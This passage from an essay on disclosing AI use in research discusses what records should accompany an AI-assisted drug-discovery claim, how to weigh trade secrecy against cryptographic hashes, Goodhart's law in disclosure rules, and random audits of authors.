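| Failed attempts | Nothing on laboratory failures | How many drugs the laboratory tested |
| Comparator | No comparison with experts' choices or simple statistical models | What either would have picked |
| State of validation | Tests in human cells | Nothing, though some headlines ignored it |

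The first and last items help a reader judge whether a result is correct, and the second and third help judge whether it is new, but no checklist can show whether it matters. The record of human interventions shows how autonomously the AI worked. Estimating how much difference the AI made requires a comparator and a record of failed attempts.

Google could have filled several of these gaps in a few sentences. The number of drugs tested is especially important. Suppose each drug had a 5% chance of producing a similar effect by luck. A laboratory that tested 20 drugs would then have had a 64% chance of at least one such success.

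### Cost, secrecy and paperwork

Keeping and checking such records takes time. No referee will read the full transcript of a search as long as the one that found ART. But a one-page summary would be enough for most readers, provided the full record exists for anyone who disputes the summary. Smaller uses of AI need much less documentation. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to require detailed disclosure, and his own disclosure is two sentences long. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, and wrote all the text himself.

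Trade secrecy is a more serious objection. A prompt can reveal an unannounced compound, and in many countries a company can lose the right to a patent if it publishes the prompt before filing. The company could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the record, which is a short code computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. It could release the file years later and prove that it was the original. But a hash can't prove that the record is complete, so an independent reviewer would still have to check for missing runs.

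*AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) calls for unpublished research to be protected by default. Thom has a personal stake in this because of the dispute with OpenAI over ChatGPT discussions. A dated hash of a draft would let people like Mestre prove what they knew and when, without showing the draft to anyone.

Disclosure rules may reward good paperwork. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If journals prefer papers with a neat AI statement, authors will learn to write neat statements. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose AI use, probably well below the true share. Johannes Schmitt, another co-author of the Leiden Declaration, says some authors hide their AI use, for example when they publish long technical papers outside their own field with the typical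 signs of bad AI writing.

Voluntary disclosure can also put honest authors at a disadvantage, because readers may give them less credit than rivals who used AI and didn't disclose it. A mandatory rule would reduce this disadvantage, but only if somebody checks. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) describes going through a week of new papers in two fields, noting which had an AI statement, and writing politely to a set of authors about their responsibility to report their methods. Journals could go further and ask for the full record behind one paper in 20, chosen at random. An author who hid AI use in ten papers would have about a 40% chance of being asked at least once.
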